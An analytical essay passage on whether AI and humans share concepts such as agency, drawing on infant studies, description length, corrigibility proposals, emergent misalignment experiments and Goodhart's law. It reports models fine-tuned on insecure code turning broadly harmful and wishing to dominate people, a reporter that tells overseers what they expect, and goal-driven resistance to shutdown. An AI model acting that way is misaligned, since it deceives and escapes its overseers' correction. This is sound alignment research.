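Models that learn from physical data reduce this problem. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared models of molecules, materials and proteins that differ in architecture, training task and type of input. The models' representations were significantly aligned, and models that performed better were more aligned. Captions can't explain this alignment, although scientists chose which substances to include and how to describe them.

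*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026) examined how 36 trained models represent the same astronomical objects in observations from different telescopes. In all 139 comparisons, the representations shared more neighbours than expected by chance, though larger models did not agree more. Duraphe and colleagues then fitted a simple formula to predict a galaxy's redshift (how far the expansion of the universe has stretched its light) from a model's embeddings of one survey's images. The formula explained about half of the variation in redshift within that survey. When they applied it unchanged to embeddings of the other survey's images, it did worse in every case than guessing the average redshift.

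This result suggests that an agent detector built for one network may not work on another. If a formula picks out agents from one network's embeddings, a second network could place the same systems near one another and still need a different formula. The two networks would share much of the concept's structure, but an engineer couldn't reuse the detector without some translation between their embeddings.

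*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as one more view of reality, alongside images and text, and predicts that whatever pushes models towards a common representation should also bring them closer to brains. Similarity to human brains doesn't show where the common concepts come from, because people wrote the text used to train language models. Monkeys are a more useful comparison because they don't read captions. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that a network trained to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variation in the activity of neurons in the higher visual areas of macaques. However, the macaque visual system is very like ours, and the network learned from categories that people had chosen.

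These results make it less likely that human data explains all the convergence. None of them is about agency, because molecules and galaxies don't pursue goals and the macaque study examined object recognition.

### Triangles that quarrel

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening like a door. They asked the students to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living things, mostly people, who fought, chased each other and hid.

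The tendency extends beyond the one culture the students came from. In 2005 Clark Barrett and colleagues showed animations of moving shapes to adults in Germany and to Shuar adults in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Both groups could distinguish chasing, fighting and courting by the movements alone.

In 2000, Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman found that a single dot looks more alive when it changes speed and direction at the same time. A program that already tracks objects could detect this with a few lines of code, which is the strongest argument that people have a short agent detector. But motion cues can also create a false impression of agency. In 2010, Tao Gao and colleagues showed that darts moving at random look like a pack hunting a disc as long as they keep pointing at it. Cues like these may direct attention to possible agents, but they aren't enough to determine which things are agents.

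### What infants expect

Infants look longer at events they don't expect. In 1995 György Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds a small circle that repeatedly jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle. Then they removed the barrier. In some trials the small circle jumped as before, and in others it went straight to the large one. The infants looked longer at the jump, although they had seen it many times and the straight path was new. A second group had seen the same jumps with the barrier out of the way, so that jumping never served a purpose. These infants did not look longer at the jump, so the movements alone can't easily explain the first group's result.

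This resembles the test Kenton and colleagues proposed, in which an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. The infants seem to have expected the circle to adapt when the barrier disappeared. In 1999 Gergely's group found the same pattern in 9-month-olds but not in 6-month-olds. The effect didn't depend on the usual signs of life, such as starting to move without a push.

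In 1998, Amanda Woodward tested whether infants follow the goal of a reach or its path. Infants watched a hand repeatedly grasp one of two toys. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions, so the hand could reach to the old place for the other toy or to a new place for the same toy. At 9 months, infants looked longer when the hand went for the other toy. The effect also appeared at 6 months, and more weakly at 5. It did not appear when a rod about the size of an arm touched the toy instead.

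With two places and two toys, "reaches to the left" and "reaches for the bear" each take one bit to specify. The infants had seen only reaches that fit both descriptions, so neither description compressed what they had seen better than the other. Their preference for the goal-based description must have come from what they already assumed about hands. Orseau and colleagues' detector also needs a prior before it receives any behavioural data.

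Some of that assumption seems to come from experience. In 2005 Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave 3-month-olds, who can barely grasp anything, mittens that stuck to toys. Only infants who had picked up toys this way before the test distinguished a new goal from a new path.

Other animals provide better evidence that some of the concept of an agent is innate. In 2010 Elena Mascalzoni and colleagues tested newly hatched chicks, which become attached to objects they see early in life. The chicks watched one object start moving by itself and set another in motion by hitting it, and they preferred the self-moving one. Magali Rochat and colleagues reported in 2008 that macaques looked longer when a person reached around a barrier that was no longer there, provided the action was familiar. Chicks and macaques haven't learned from human language, so these results reduce the shared-data problem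 for agency, which no comparison of language models can do. But birds, monkeys and people all had to deal with predators and companions, so the agreement fits Kulveit's convergence under similar pressures as well as the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The infant studies support an early readiness to detect self-propelled movement and a concept of efficient action that develops during the first year. Many of the experiments tested only a few dozen infants, which is a reason for caution. A well-known 2007 study found that infants prefer a shape that helps another up a hill to one that hinders it. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues reported that this finding did not replicate when 37 laboratories repeated the experiment together, with about half of the infants choosing the helper. The 2007 study was similarly small, though it tested which shape infants liked, not whether they detected goals.

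### Machine versions of the infant tests

In 2021 Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues turned studies of this kind into the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. The model gets eight short videos of a simple shape moving towards objects on a grid, then two test videos, one that fits the shape's earlier behaviour and one that doesn't. It passes if its predictions are less accurate for the video that doesn't fit, so random guessing scores 50 per cent. The tasks cover stable preferences, differences between individuals, blocked goals, efficient routes, and the use of one object to reach another.

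Gala Stojnić and colleagues tested 11-month-olds on the benchmark in 2023. The infants expected a shape to go for a particular object rather than a particular place, and to take an efficient route. Neural networks trained on the benchmark's practice videos did not show the same expectations.

In 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did far better with a program that has a built-in planner. It assumes that shapes plan efficient routes to goals, uses Bayes' rule to infer which goals they have, and solved nearly all the tasks. It also starts with a description of the grid, so it gets most of its frame in advance, as Orseau and colleagues' detector does. In 2024 Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues got better results than earlier neural networks on three of the five tasks with a network that represents each scene as a graph of objects and their relations. All these networks were small and were trained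 on little besides the benchmark's videos, so their failures don't show how a large current model would perform.

Networks can learn to infer goals without any human data. In 2018 Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves of many artificial agents on an 11 by 11 grid, where different agents preferred different coloured objects. The network could predict from an agent's past behaviour which object the agent would head for next, and its internal summaries of agents with the same preference clustered together. This supports the earlier suggestion that a learner surrounded by agents with different goals benefits from representing goals in general.

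But a model could do perfectly in both studies without being able to tell agents from other things. The moving shapes in the benchmark are all agents, and Rabinowitz and colleagues' network never had to distinguish its agents from marbles or falling stones.

### Beliefs and goals inside language models

Language models can answer questions about what characters in a story believe, but correct answers may come from familiar patterns in the text. In 2023 Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to well-known puzzles, such as making a container transparent, could make a leading model give wrong answers. Researchers have therefore also examined the models' internal activity.

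In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues gave a language model with seven billion parameters stories in which something changes and the main character may or may not notice. Using a linear formula, they could determine from the model's activity whether a statement was true according to the character and, separately, whether it was true in fact. Adding the corresponding pattern to the activity changed the model's answers, so the model was using this information and not merely storing it.

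Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail in 2025, using stories in which two characters each filled a container with a different drink. The researchers copied the model's internal activity from one story into another to see which part of it changed the answer. The model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, marked each character, container and drink by its order in the story, and used these marks to look up the right combination when it reached the question. If one character could see the other, the model used further information to link the observed character's actions to what the observer knew.

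This is good evidence that language models represent beliefs separately from facts, but weaker evidence that they have a general concept of an agent. The stories name their characters and describe them with verbs such as "sees" and "believes", so the model doesn't have to work out who the agents are. A harder test would fit a formula to descriptions of animals with all such verbs removed, then apply it to firms, robots and thermostats. If the formula still worked, the model would have something closer to the notebook that animals, firms and programs share in Demski's account. Repeating the test on a network trained without human data would be the best check on where the concept came from.

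### The length of a learned concept

No published study appears to have measured the description length of an agent concept in a trained network or in a brain. The closest result comes from Yuheng Wu and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that altering as little as 0.001 per cent of a language model's parameters greatly reduced its scores on questions about beliefs. This doesn't mean that the concept fits into those parameters, because an ability can depend on parameters that contain only a small part of its mechanism. The changes also disturbed how the model keeps track of word order.

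In 2020, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov proposed measuring how many bits it takes to send the correct labels for a set of examples to someone who already has a neural network's activity for each one. The total includes both the rule that reads the labels from the activity and the corrections for the rule's mistakes. Applied to agents, this method would give an upper limit on something close to K(agent | world model).

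Suppose a layer of the network has 4,096 units, and comparing a weighted sum of ten of them with a threshold is enough to identify agents. Naming the ten units takes about 98 bits. With eight bits for each weight and for the threshold, the rule takes about 186 bits, within the range that supporters of a short definition have in mind. That figure leaves out the network itself, which takes 112 billion bits if it has seven billion parameters of 16 bits each. The experiment would also need labelled examples, so the researchers would have to decide in advance whether to label the thermostat an agent.

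## How much must be communicated to pick out the concept

A 186-bit rule that identifies agents from ten units of a trained network is useful only to someone who knows which units and weights to use. An engineer who doesn't know them has to supply the same information in another form, usually by labelling examples. This takes more examples when the concept has a longer description.

### Counting labels

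A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information. If a learner starts with 2^K concepts it considers equally likely, no label is certain to rule out more than half of them, so the learner needs at least K labels to be sure of singling one out. Most labels carry less than one bit. A label that was 99 per cent likely to be "no", such as the label for a rock, carries only 0.08 bits on average.

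In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a guarantee for examples drawn at random, in a paper called *Occam's Razor*. Suppose the learner considers only concepts it can describe in K bits, and picks any one that fits all the examples. With confidence 1 − δ, its choice will be wrong on at most a share ε of new cases if the number of examples is at least

m = (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

A concept that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases fits m random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^K concepts, so the probability that at least one such concept fits all m examples is at most 2^K × e^(−εm). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula. The table uses 1 per cent for both ε and δ.

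| Length in bits | Examples | What might have this length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,850 | A choice from a numbered list of a million concepts |
| 100 | 7,400 | One boundary in a system with 100 components |
| 186 | 13,400 | The rule that uses ten units of a network |
| 10,000 | 694,000 | Orseau and colleagues' grid detector, on a rough estimate |
| 1,000,000 | 69 million | A full agent detector, if the sceptics are right |

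Choosing among a million concepts takes 20 labels if the examples are well chosen, but the formula gives 1,850 if they are random. More are needed because a random example rarely rules out a concept that is nearly right. Two concepts that disagree about 1 per cent of cases get the same label in 99 examples out of 100.

The guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, the right concept is one of those the learner considers, and the new cases come from the same source as the examples. An engineer who labels animals and household objects gets no guarantee about trading programs. Even when the source stays the same, the learner can misclassify rare cases. If one case in 1,000 is a robot with a frozen policy, a learner can get every such robot wrong and still have an error rate of only 0.1 per cent. Lowering ε from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would force the learner to get most of these robots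 right, but would require 100 times as many examples.

### Why children need so few examples

Wentworth makes the same point with apples. A one-megabyte image contains 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and each way of dividing them into apples and non-apples is a possible concept. A learner with no preference among these concepts would need a label for every image. Toddlers can usually recognise apples after being shown one to three. Nearly all the information must therefore come from the way the brain is built or from what the child has seen without labels.

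Once a child has divided the world into kinds of thing, learning a word only requires working out which kind it names. Suppose a child has a million concepts, and each applies to something in one scene in a thousand. When a parent says a new word, about 1,000 concepts apply to something in view. When the parent says it again in another scene, only about one wrong concept will have applied both times, and a third scene will probably eliminate that one too. Each scene supplies about ten bits, because most things are absent from most scenes.

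One example can supply ten bits without contradicting the limit of one bit per label, because the parent's choice of when to speak also carries information. In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum tested how children use such choices. Children who had seen a made-up word applied to one Dalmatian sometimes extended it to other dogs, and children who had seen it applied to three Dalmatians did so less often. If the word meant "dog" and one dog in 50 were a Dalmatian, three examples picked at random would all be Dalmatians with probability 1 in 125,000, which gives 17 bits of evidence for the narrower meaning.

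An engineer might be able to teach "agent" to a capable model with a few examples. Together, a fox, a bank and a chess program would rule out "animal", "company" and "software", because no one of those categories includes all three. The reduction in description length is the difference between K(agent) and K(agent | world model), and it depends on the model already having something close to our concept.

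### Examples that also fit a rival

Three scenes are enough for the child only if the wrong concepts vary independently of the right one. "Dog" and "pet" don't vary independently, so three family dogs fit both concepts. For agency, the corresponding wrong concept is "what people call an agent". If people supply the labels, this concept fits all of them, including the mistaken ones.

Suppose people mislabel 2 per cent of cases, in ways that a good model of people can predict. If a learner uses the concept of agency to predict the labels, it has to encode the mistakes as noise, which takes 0.14 bits per label, or 141 bits over 1,000 labels. The rival concept, which predicts how people label cases, mistakes included, doesn't need these extra bits. A learner that selects the shortest total description will choose the rival unless it takes at least 141 bits more to specify than agency does. With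 10,000 labels from the same people the gap grows to about 1,400 bits, so collecting more data of the same kind makes the problem worse.

For borderline systems such as thermostats, the two concepts may not differ, since there may be no fact about agency beyond how people use the word. They differ when people lack information about a system. Suppose engineers tell a machine never to build another agent. A machine that had learned the rival concept could build one disguised as an accounting program and still obey the instruction as it understood it, because people wouldn't recognize the program as an agent.

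Wentworth described a more general version in 2020 and called it the pointers problem. People's values mostly concern things they infer rather than observe directly. Parents want their children to be safe, and a convincing video of safe children would not satisfy them. Safety is a latent variable in the parents' model of the world, and to act on it, an AI needs to find the corresponding variable in its own model, which may be organised quite differently. The theorems on natural latents describe conditions under which the AI's variables determine the parents'. Even then, someone has to specify which function of the AI's variables matches the parents' latent. Some human latents may correspond to nothing, as when people want the spirits of their ancestors to be content.

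*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates the difficulty with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show, and it predicts so well that its model presumably includes whether the diamond is there. The engineers train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault from the AI's internal activity. They use cases in which people are sure of the answer. Training could produce either of two reporters:

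- The direct translator finds the AI's own variable for the diamond and reports its value.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe, and gives that as the answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator both answer every training question correctly. But if a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it in front of the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

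The honest reporter may not be the shorter one. A capable AI has a detailed model of people, so the human simulator may only need to use that model, whereas the direct translator has to connect two different accounts of the world. If the simulator is 50 bits shorter, a learner that weights programs by length favours it by 2^50 to one. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising long reporters, slow reporters and several other kinds. For each penalty, they could describe a possible AI for which training would still produce the simulator, though they don't claim that such AIs are likely.

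### Human values or corrigibility

How many bits the engineers have to convey depends on what they want the AI to care about, and alignment researchers disagree about that. In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky (2016) argues that an AI would need a large amount of information, in Kolmogorov's sense, to do right without further human guidance. He cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of 18 things people value for their own sake, including health, beauty, friendship, freedom and a good reputation. The entries don't seem to reduce to one another.

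Yudkowsky contrasts this with learning facts, which he thinks has a short core. Roughly, that core is a preference for simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. Natural selection gave people enough of it to find fruit trees and avoid snakes, and the same abilities later let them work out how the planets move. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on many moral problems may still fail on a new kind. In his example, programmers try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI proposes filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After more explanation and labelled data, it suggests a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a simulated world. Each time, the programmers discover that they want something their earlier answers didn't imply.

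For illustration, Yudkowsky supposes that a complete definition takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits. By the Occam formula, about 555,000 random examples would be enough for an error rate of 1 per cent. He worries that the examples might leave 50 of the bytes undetermined, so that 2^400 definitions would still fit them. He also thinks that values are fragile, so a definition with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value, for instance because it omits the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy it. In that case, an error rate of 1 per cent would give little reassurance. Katja Grace questioned this in 2019, noting that faces are complicated too, yet programs that learn to generate pictures of them don't leave out the nose.

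Yudkowsky argues partly from the fact that few strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed much. A string picked at random is therefore unlikely to be very compressible, but this doesn't show that human values resemble a random string. He accepts that a very short program might pick out human values by re-running evolution until a species like ours appeared. He excludes such programs because of the computation they would need and because they might create and discard a hundred billion intelligent species. His claim therefore covers only definitions that engineers could acceptably use, so it is narrower than the claim that K(human values) is large.

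A short definition of agency would help only a little with a task of this size. An AI would need the concept to find the beings whose friendship and freedom matter, but conveying 300 bits of an 8,000-bit definition would still leave 7,700 to convey.

Agency makes up a larger part of corrigibility. Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility probably has a core much simpler than human values, perhaps one that aliens would also discover if they tried to build an AI that accepted correction. But he expects labelled examples to be a poor way to convey it. He regards deference as unnatural for a mind, because almost any system with a goal will achieve less of it after being switched off, and so has a reason to avoid that. He notes that natural selection rewarded reproduction for millions of years without producing people who defer to natural selection.

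Corrigibility can be both simple and hard to learn. By the Occam formula, a short concept needs few examples, but this applies to its length in the learner's own language. A concept that is short in the language of some future theory may be a long list of exceptions for a network that represents behaviour in terms of goals. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's view, another alignment researcher suggested that with the right conception of goals, one sentence might separate corrigible systems from the rest, but that nobody knows how to give an AI that conception. K(corrigibility | theory of goals) would then be small, and K(theory of goals) unknown.

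Max Harms is more hopeful. In 2024 he proposed that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal. He thinks obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down all follow from this one simple idea, so developers wouldn't have to specify each separately. A corrigible AI treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and helps the people it serves to find and fix its flaws. Harms expects existing methods to produce such behaviour fairly well in familiar settings. He also thinks a nearly corrigible AI will help its developers make it more corrigible, which would make errors in the initial training less serious. He concedes that the AI could instead become less corrigible, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives, and doesn't know which is more likely.

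Harms believes corrigibility is simple, which suggests that it might have a short formula. He proposed a measure based on how far outcomes depend on the values of the person in charge, but later reported that it had failed catastrophically. The measure subtracted one expected utility from another, so an AI could increase the result by lowering the second. Like any failed attempt at compression, this is only weak evidence that no short formula exists.

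Harms's idea relies on the concept of agency throughout. To help people correct it, the AI has to identify them, distinguish what they want from what they type, and tell whether they are gaining or losing control. "Do what this agent wants" may well be shorter than a list of what the agent wants. Wentworth has suggested that corrigibility might follow from a theory of agency. If an AI built a second AI to help it, the two would act as a single optimiser of the first AI's goal, and the arrangement that made this possible might also work between a person and an AI. He adds that a mathematically simple target would make it easier to check that engineers had found the right concept inside a network.

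However, some of what people mean by corrigibility depends on human expectations. Someone who asks for a cup of coffee doesn't want the AI to take over a plantation to guarantee the supply. To follow the instruction "don't overdo it", the AI has to know what humans consider excessive, and a theory that applied equally to bacteria and aliens wouldn't specify that. So a description of corrigibility, like one of agency, might need a long list of human details in addition to a short core.

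### What it costs to agree

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much people and AI systems have to tell one another before they agree. In his model there are N agents and M objectives, and each objective scores every possible state of the world between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state they are in. They exchange messages and update their beliefs until, with high probability, their estimates of the score on each objective differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method of communication needs at least on the order of

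M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits, even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

The bound doubles when the number of objectives doubles, and it grows a hundredfold when there are ten times as many agents. Precision has a much smaller effect, since reducing the error from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent only doubles the bound. With one person, one AI, an error of 1 per cent and an objective for each of Frankena's 18 entries, the bound is about 480 bits times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

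That is not many bits, yet Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable. This conclusion holds only if there are an enormous number of objectives, for example because people want something different in each state of the world. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10^30 possible states. Nobody has shown that human values require anywhere near that many separate objectives, and they don't if one principle covers many states.

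For a narrower class of methods, Nayebi obtains a stronger bound. Each message may change beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents must first construct a shared starting belief in a particular way. The lower bound is then on the order of

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε))

where D is the number of states and ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. With 10^30 states, this is hopeless unless the agents already nearly agree. He also considers agents with limited computing power, who learn about one another by sampling. If their beliefs differ only by one part in a million, they may need about a million samples before they can detect it. Both results concern worst cases, so they warn against expecting agreement about every rare event but don't estimate the cost of a typical conversation.

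In this model the agents can already evaluate every objective in every state and differ only in what they believe about the world. The bits needed to pick out a concept are therefore additional to Nayebi's bound. For example, "the operators can still switch the machine off" counts as one objective, whether defining an operator takes 20 bits or 20 million.

Nayebi recommends small sets of objectives that nearly everyone can agree on, and in follow-up work he proposes five for corrigibility. In order of priority, the AI defers to people, keeps its off switch working, tells the truth, avoids irreversible effects and does its task. The number of objectives, M, is therefore 5, but the list depends on a concept of agency, with human additions, at least as much as Harms's proposal does.

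Nayebi argues that bits count towards the total wherever they come from. That is correct, even if an AI can learn most of what it needs from ordinary text and people only have to supply a pointer to the concept. But bits from text are much easier to obtain than bits from people. The text used to train a large model contains hundreds of trillions of bits in raw form, while a person who labels one case a minute supplies at most 60 bits an hour.

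### What narrow training teaches

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of which concept a language model learns when its examples fit several. Jan Betley and colleagues took a model already trained to be helpful and harmless and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them to the user. Afterwards the model also gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to code. It recommended dangerous activities and expressed a wish to dominate people. Experts surveyed before the results came out failed to predict this effect, which is known as emergent misalignment.

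The same group found a similar effect without any harmful content. A model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. "Use old names for birds" and "it is the nineteenth century" fit the examples equally well, but training favoured the second, which is broader.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with new sets of examples, including bad medical advice, in models with as few as 500 million parameters. They also made a model broadly misaligned with a single rank-1 adapter, which alters a table of weights by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, such an adapter changes 25 million weights but takes only 10,000 numbers to specify, or 160,000 bits at 16 bits each. For a table of that size, the broad disposition therefore takes at most 160,000 bits to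 specify given the model, and probably far fewer.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared two ways a model can fit a set of bad medical advice. It can become harmful in general (the broad solution) or only about medicine (the narrow solution). Fine-tuning on the advice alone led to the broad solution. A network can also learn the narrow one, and to get it they added a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the group's earlier research update, describes the resulting models as giving bad medical advice while answering general questions normally.

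The general solution was nevertheless more efficient and more stable. It fitted the bad advice better for a change of a given size, and small random disturbances to the change degraded it less. A count of bits suggests why. The narrow solution needs the harmful disposition plus a condition restricting it to medicine. If naming one subject out of 1,000 takes ten bits, a learner that weights rules by length favours the general rule by about a thousand to one. Examples drawn only from medicine can't change those odds, because both rules predict them equally well. The penalty added the missing evidence about how the model should behave outside medicine. The comparison with program length is loose, though, because Soligo and colleagues measured the size of changes to a network, not the length of a description.

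In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for the narrow solution without adding a penalty. They trained a model on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training. No run fitted the advice as well as the others while behaving clearly better on general questions. They also fine-tuned one model on the lowest-rated answers to chemistry questions from a public website, and another on the highest-rated answers. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated caused some too. A model can hardly have learned from good answers that it should be harmful, so part of the effect may come from the model losing some of its earlier safety training.

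In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the popular explanation that the model adopts an evil persona. For 822 test questions, they measured how far each question was from the training examples in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Harmful answers became less common as the distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training set. They averaged over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the best layer of each network, so the relation for single questions is probably weaker. When they instructed a model to act as an evil character, the rate of harmful answers did not depend on distance.

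The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as computer functions that return the same advice, and insecure code as conversations, which reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 per cent on average. They also compared the directions in which fine-tuning had shifted the networks' activity. In one model, the shifts from medical and financial advice were very similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 is identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. The training sets therefore don't all lead to one shared concept of harmfulness.

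*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but largely because the good answers differed in length from the bad ones. When the lengths matched, the quick recovery disappeared, and the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

The experiments suggest that training selects whatever fits the examples with the smallest change to what the network already does. The learned behavior often extends beyond the examples, but it extends to inputs the network treats as similar, and that similarity can be in format or length as well as meaning. None of the experiments tried to teach a model what an agent is. If developers fine-tuned a model on examples in which it defers to its operators, the model might also defer in many situations the examples didn't cover, as Harms hopes. But if only the operators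 give orders in the examples, "defer to your operators" and "defer to whoever gives the orders" fit equally well. To rule out the second, the developers would have to include cases in which someone else gives the orders and the model refuses.

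## Whether a shared concept holds under strong optimisation

Developers can add examples to separate two concepts only in situations they think of, but a machine that searches a huge number of plans will also reach situations they didn't think of. If it picks the plan that scores highest under its own version of a concept, that plan will tend to score higher under its version than under ours. Two concepts can therefore match on every case anyone has checked and still differ on the plan the machine chooses. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

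### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose the true values of possible plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The machine can't observe the true value, so it picks the plan with the highest proxy, where

proxy = true value + error

and the error is independent of the true value. In one version, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the other they have heavy tails: they are positive or negative with equal probability, and their size exceeds x with probability (0.25/x)² for any x above 0.25. One such error in 100 is larger than 2.5, and one in 10,000 is larger than 25. Typical errors are about the same size in both versions, with a median of 0.34 for the bell curve and 0.35 for the heavy tails.

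The table gives the median proxy and the average true value of the plan the machine picks.

| Plans searched | Best true value available | Bell-curve errors: proxy | Bell-curve errors: true value | Heavy-tailed errors: proxy | Heavy-tailed errors: true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 210 | 0.02 |

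With bell-curve errors, error makes up a fifth of the chosen plan's proxy on average, however many plans the machine searches. A longer search widens the gap between the plan's proxy and its true value from 0.3 to 1.1, but it still finds better plans. With heavy-tailed errors, a million plans include some errors in the hundreds and hardly any true values above 5. The chosen plan has the highest proxy because of its large error, and its true value is close to that of a plan picked at random. In 2023 Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas proved more generally that, under mild conditions, if the error has heavy tails and the true value doesn't, the expected true value falls back to the average as selection gets stronger.

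With ten plans to choose from, or 3.3 bits of optimisation power in Yudkowsky's measure, the two kinds of error are almost equally harmless. With a million plans, or 20 bits, one kind is still tolerable but the other is ruinous. An engineer who tested the proxy on a few dozen typical plans might not find out which kind of error it had.

Real errors often depend on the plan, because a proxy usually leaves something out. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter. The true value of a world is x + y, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and limited resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A world with 3 of each has a value of 6, and the best possible world has about 6.6. A planner who can measure only happiness will raise x to about 4.2 and let y fall to zero, for a total value of about 4.2.

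Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who introduced the model in 2020, proved that maximising such a proxy pushes everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Neth adds that this leaves the world worse than it was at the start if some omitted feature is now above its minimum and every feasible world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This condition fails if the planner starts with 2 of each, in which case the same maximisation raises the value from 4 to 4.2. The results describe only where the process ends, not how soon the damage begins.

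### Image classifiers under pressure

Kulveit, who expects learners to share concepts only under similar conditions, illustrates the danger with image classifiers. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes an ordinary classifier that labels a photograph of an apple as people do. But a search can find a change to the photograph, barely visible to people, that makes the network label it a toaster with high confidence. Searching for the image that the network rates as most apple-like also leads away from the human concept, even though that search doesn't aim to deceive.

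Kulveit then discusses a method, published by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan in 2024, that seemed to bring a network's concepts much closer to ours. The network receives copies of each image at several resolutions and has to classify them consistently. It resisted standard attacks far better than ordinary networks do, and the changes that still fooled it made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white areas as snow, and another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by making it green and giving it spikes. Kulveit concludes that networks can learn human-like visual concepts from ordinary images, provided their design makes them treat an object the same way at every scale.

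The method proved far less robust in an independent evaluation later in 2024. It had scored well against the standard attacks, which served as a proxy for robustness, but Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr found that its randomness and its way of combining predictions had misdirected those attacks. When they adapted their attacks to the method, its accuracy fell from 62 to 4 per cent on a set of images with ten categories, and from 48 to 1 per cent on a set with 100. The adapted attacks changed no pixel value by more than about 3 per cent of its range.

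An older approach, training the network on images altered to mislead it, has a better record. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used it to reach 74 per cent accuracy on the ten-category set under a standard collection of attacks. The best networks get nearly 100 per cent on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues projected that, with bigger networks and more data, accuracy would level off at about 90 per cent. They estimated that human accuracy would level off there too, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues found that images altered to fool networks trained this way often look to people like the wrong category too.

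The first half of Kulveit's illustration, that agreement on natural images is poor evidence of agreement on images that someone has optimised, therefore still holds. The multi-resolution network no longer supports the second half, that the right design makes a network's concepts human-like enough to withstand optimisation. Training on altered images gives some support to a weaker claim, but mainly for the kinds and sizes of change that the developers trained against, and a machine that rearranges a town is not limited to those changes.

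### True names

Wentworth thinks some definitions escape Goodhart's law. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), he calls such a definition a "True Name", meaning a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended under strong optimisation. He considers a secure device that might leak its internal signals by radio. Engineers could ensure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the internal one, but a clever listener might still recover information from subtler statistics.

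For a simple case, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leaked signal Y is X². The correlation between them is exactly zero, yet a listener who receives a 0 knows that X is 0. Mutual information detects this leak:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log2 [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

Here it comes to 0.92 bits. If the mutual information is zero, X and Y are independent, and no listener, however clever, can learn anything about X from Y.

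Correlation and mutual information both have short formulas, so a concept's description length doesn't show whether it will hold under strong optimisation. Wentworth suggests proving that anything that fits the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept, and confirming this by experiment.

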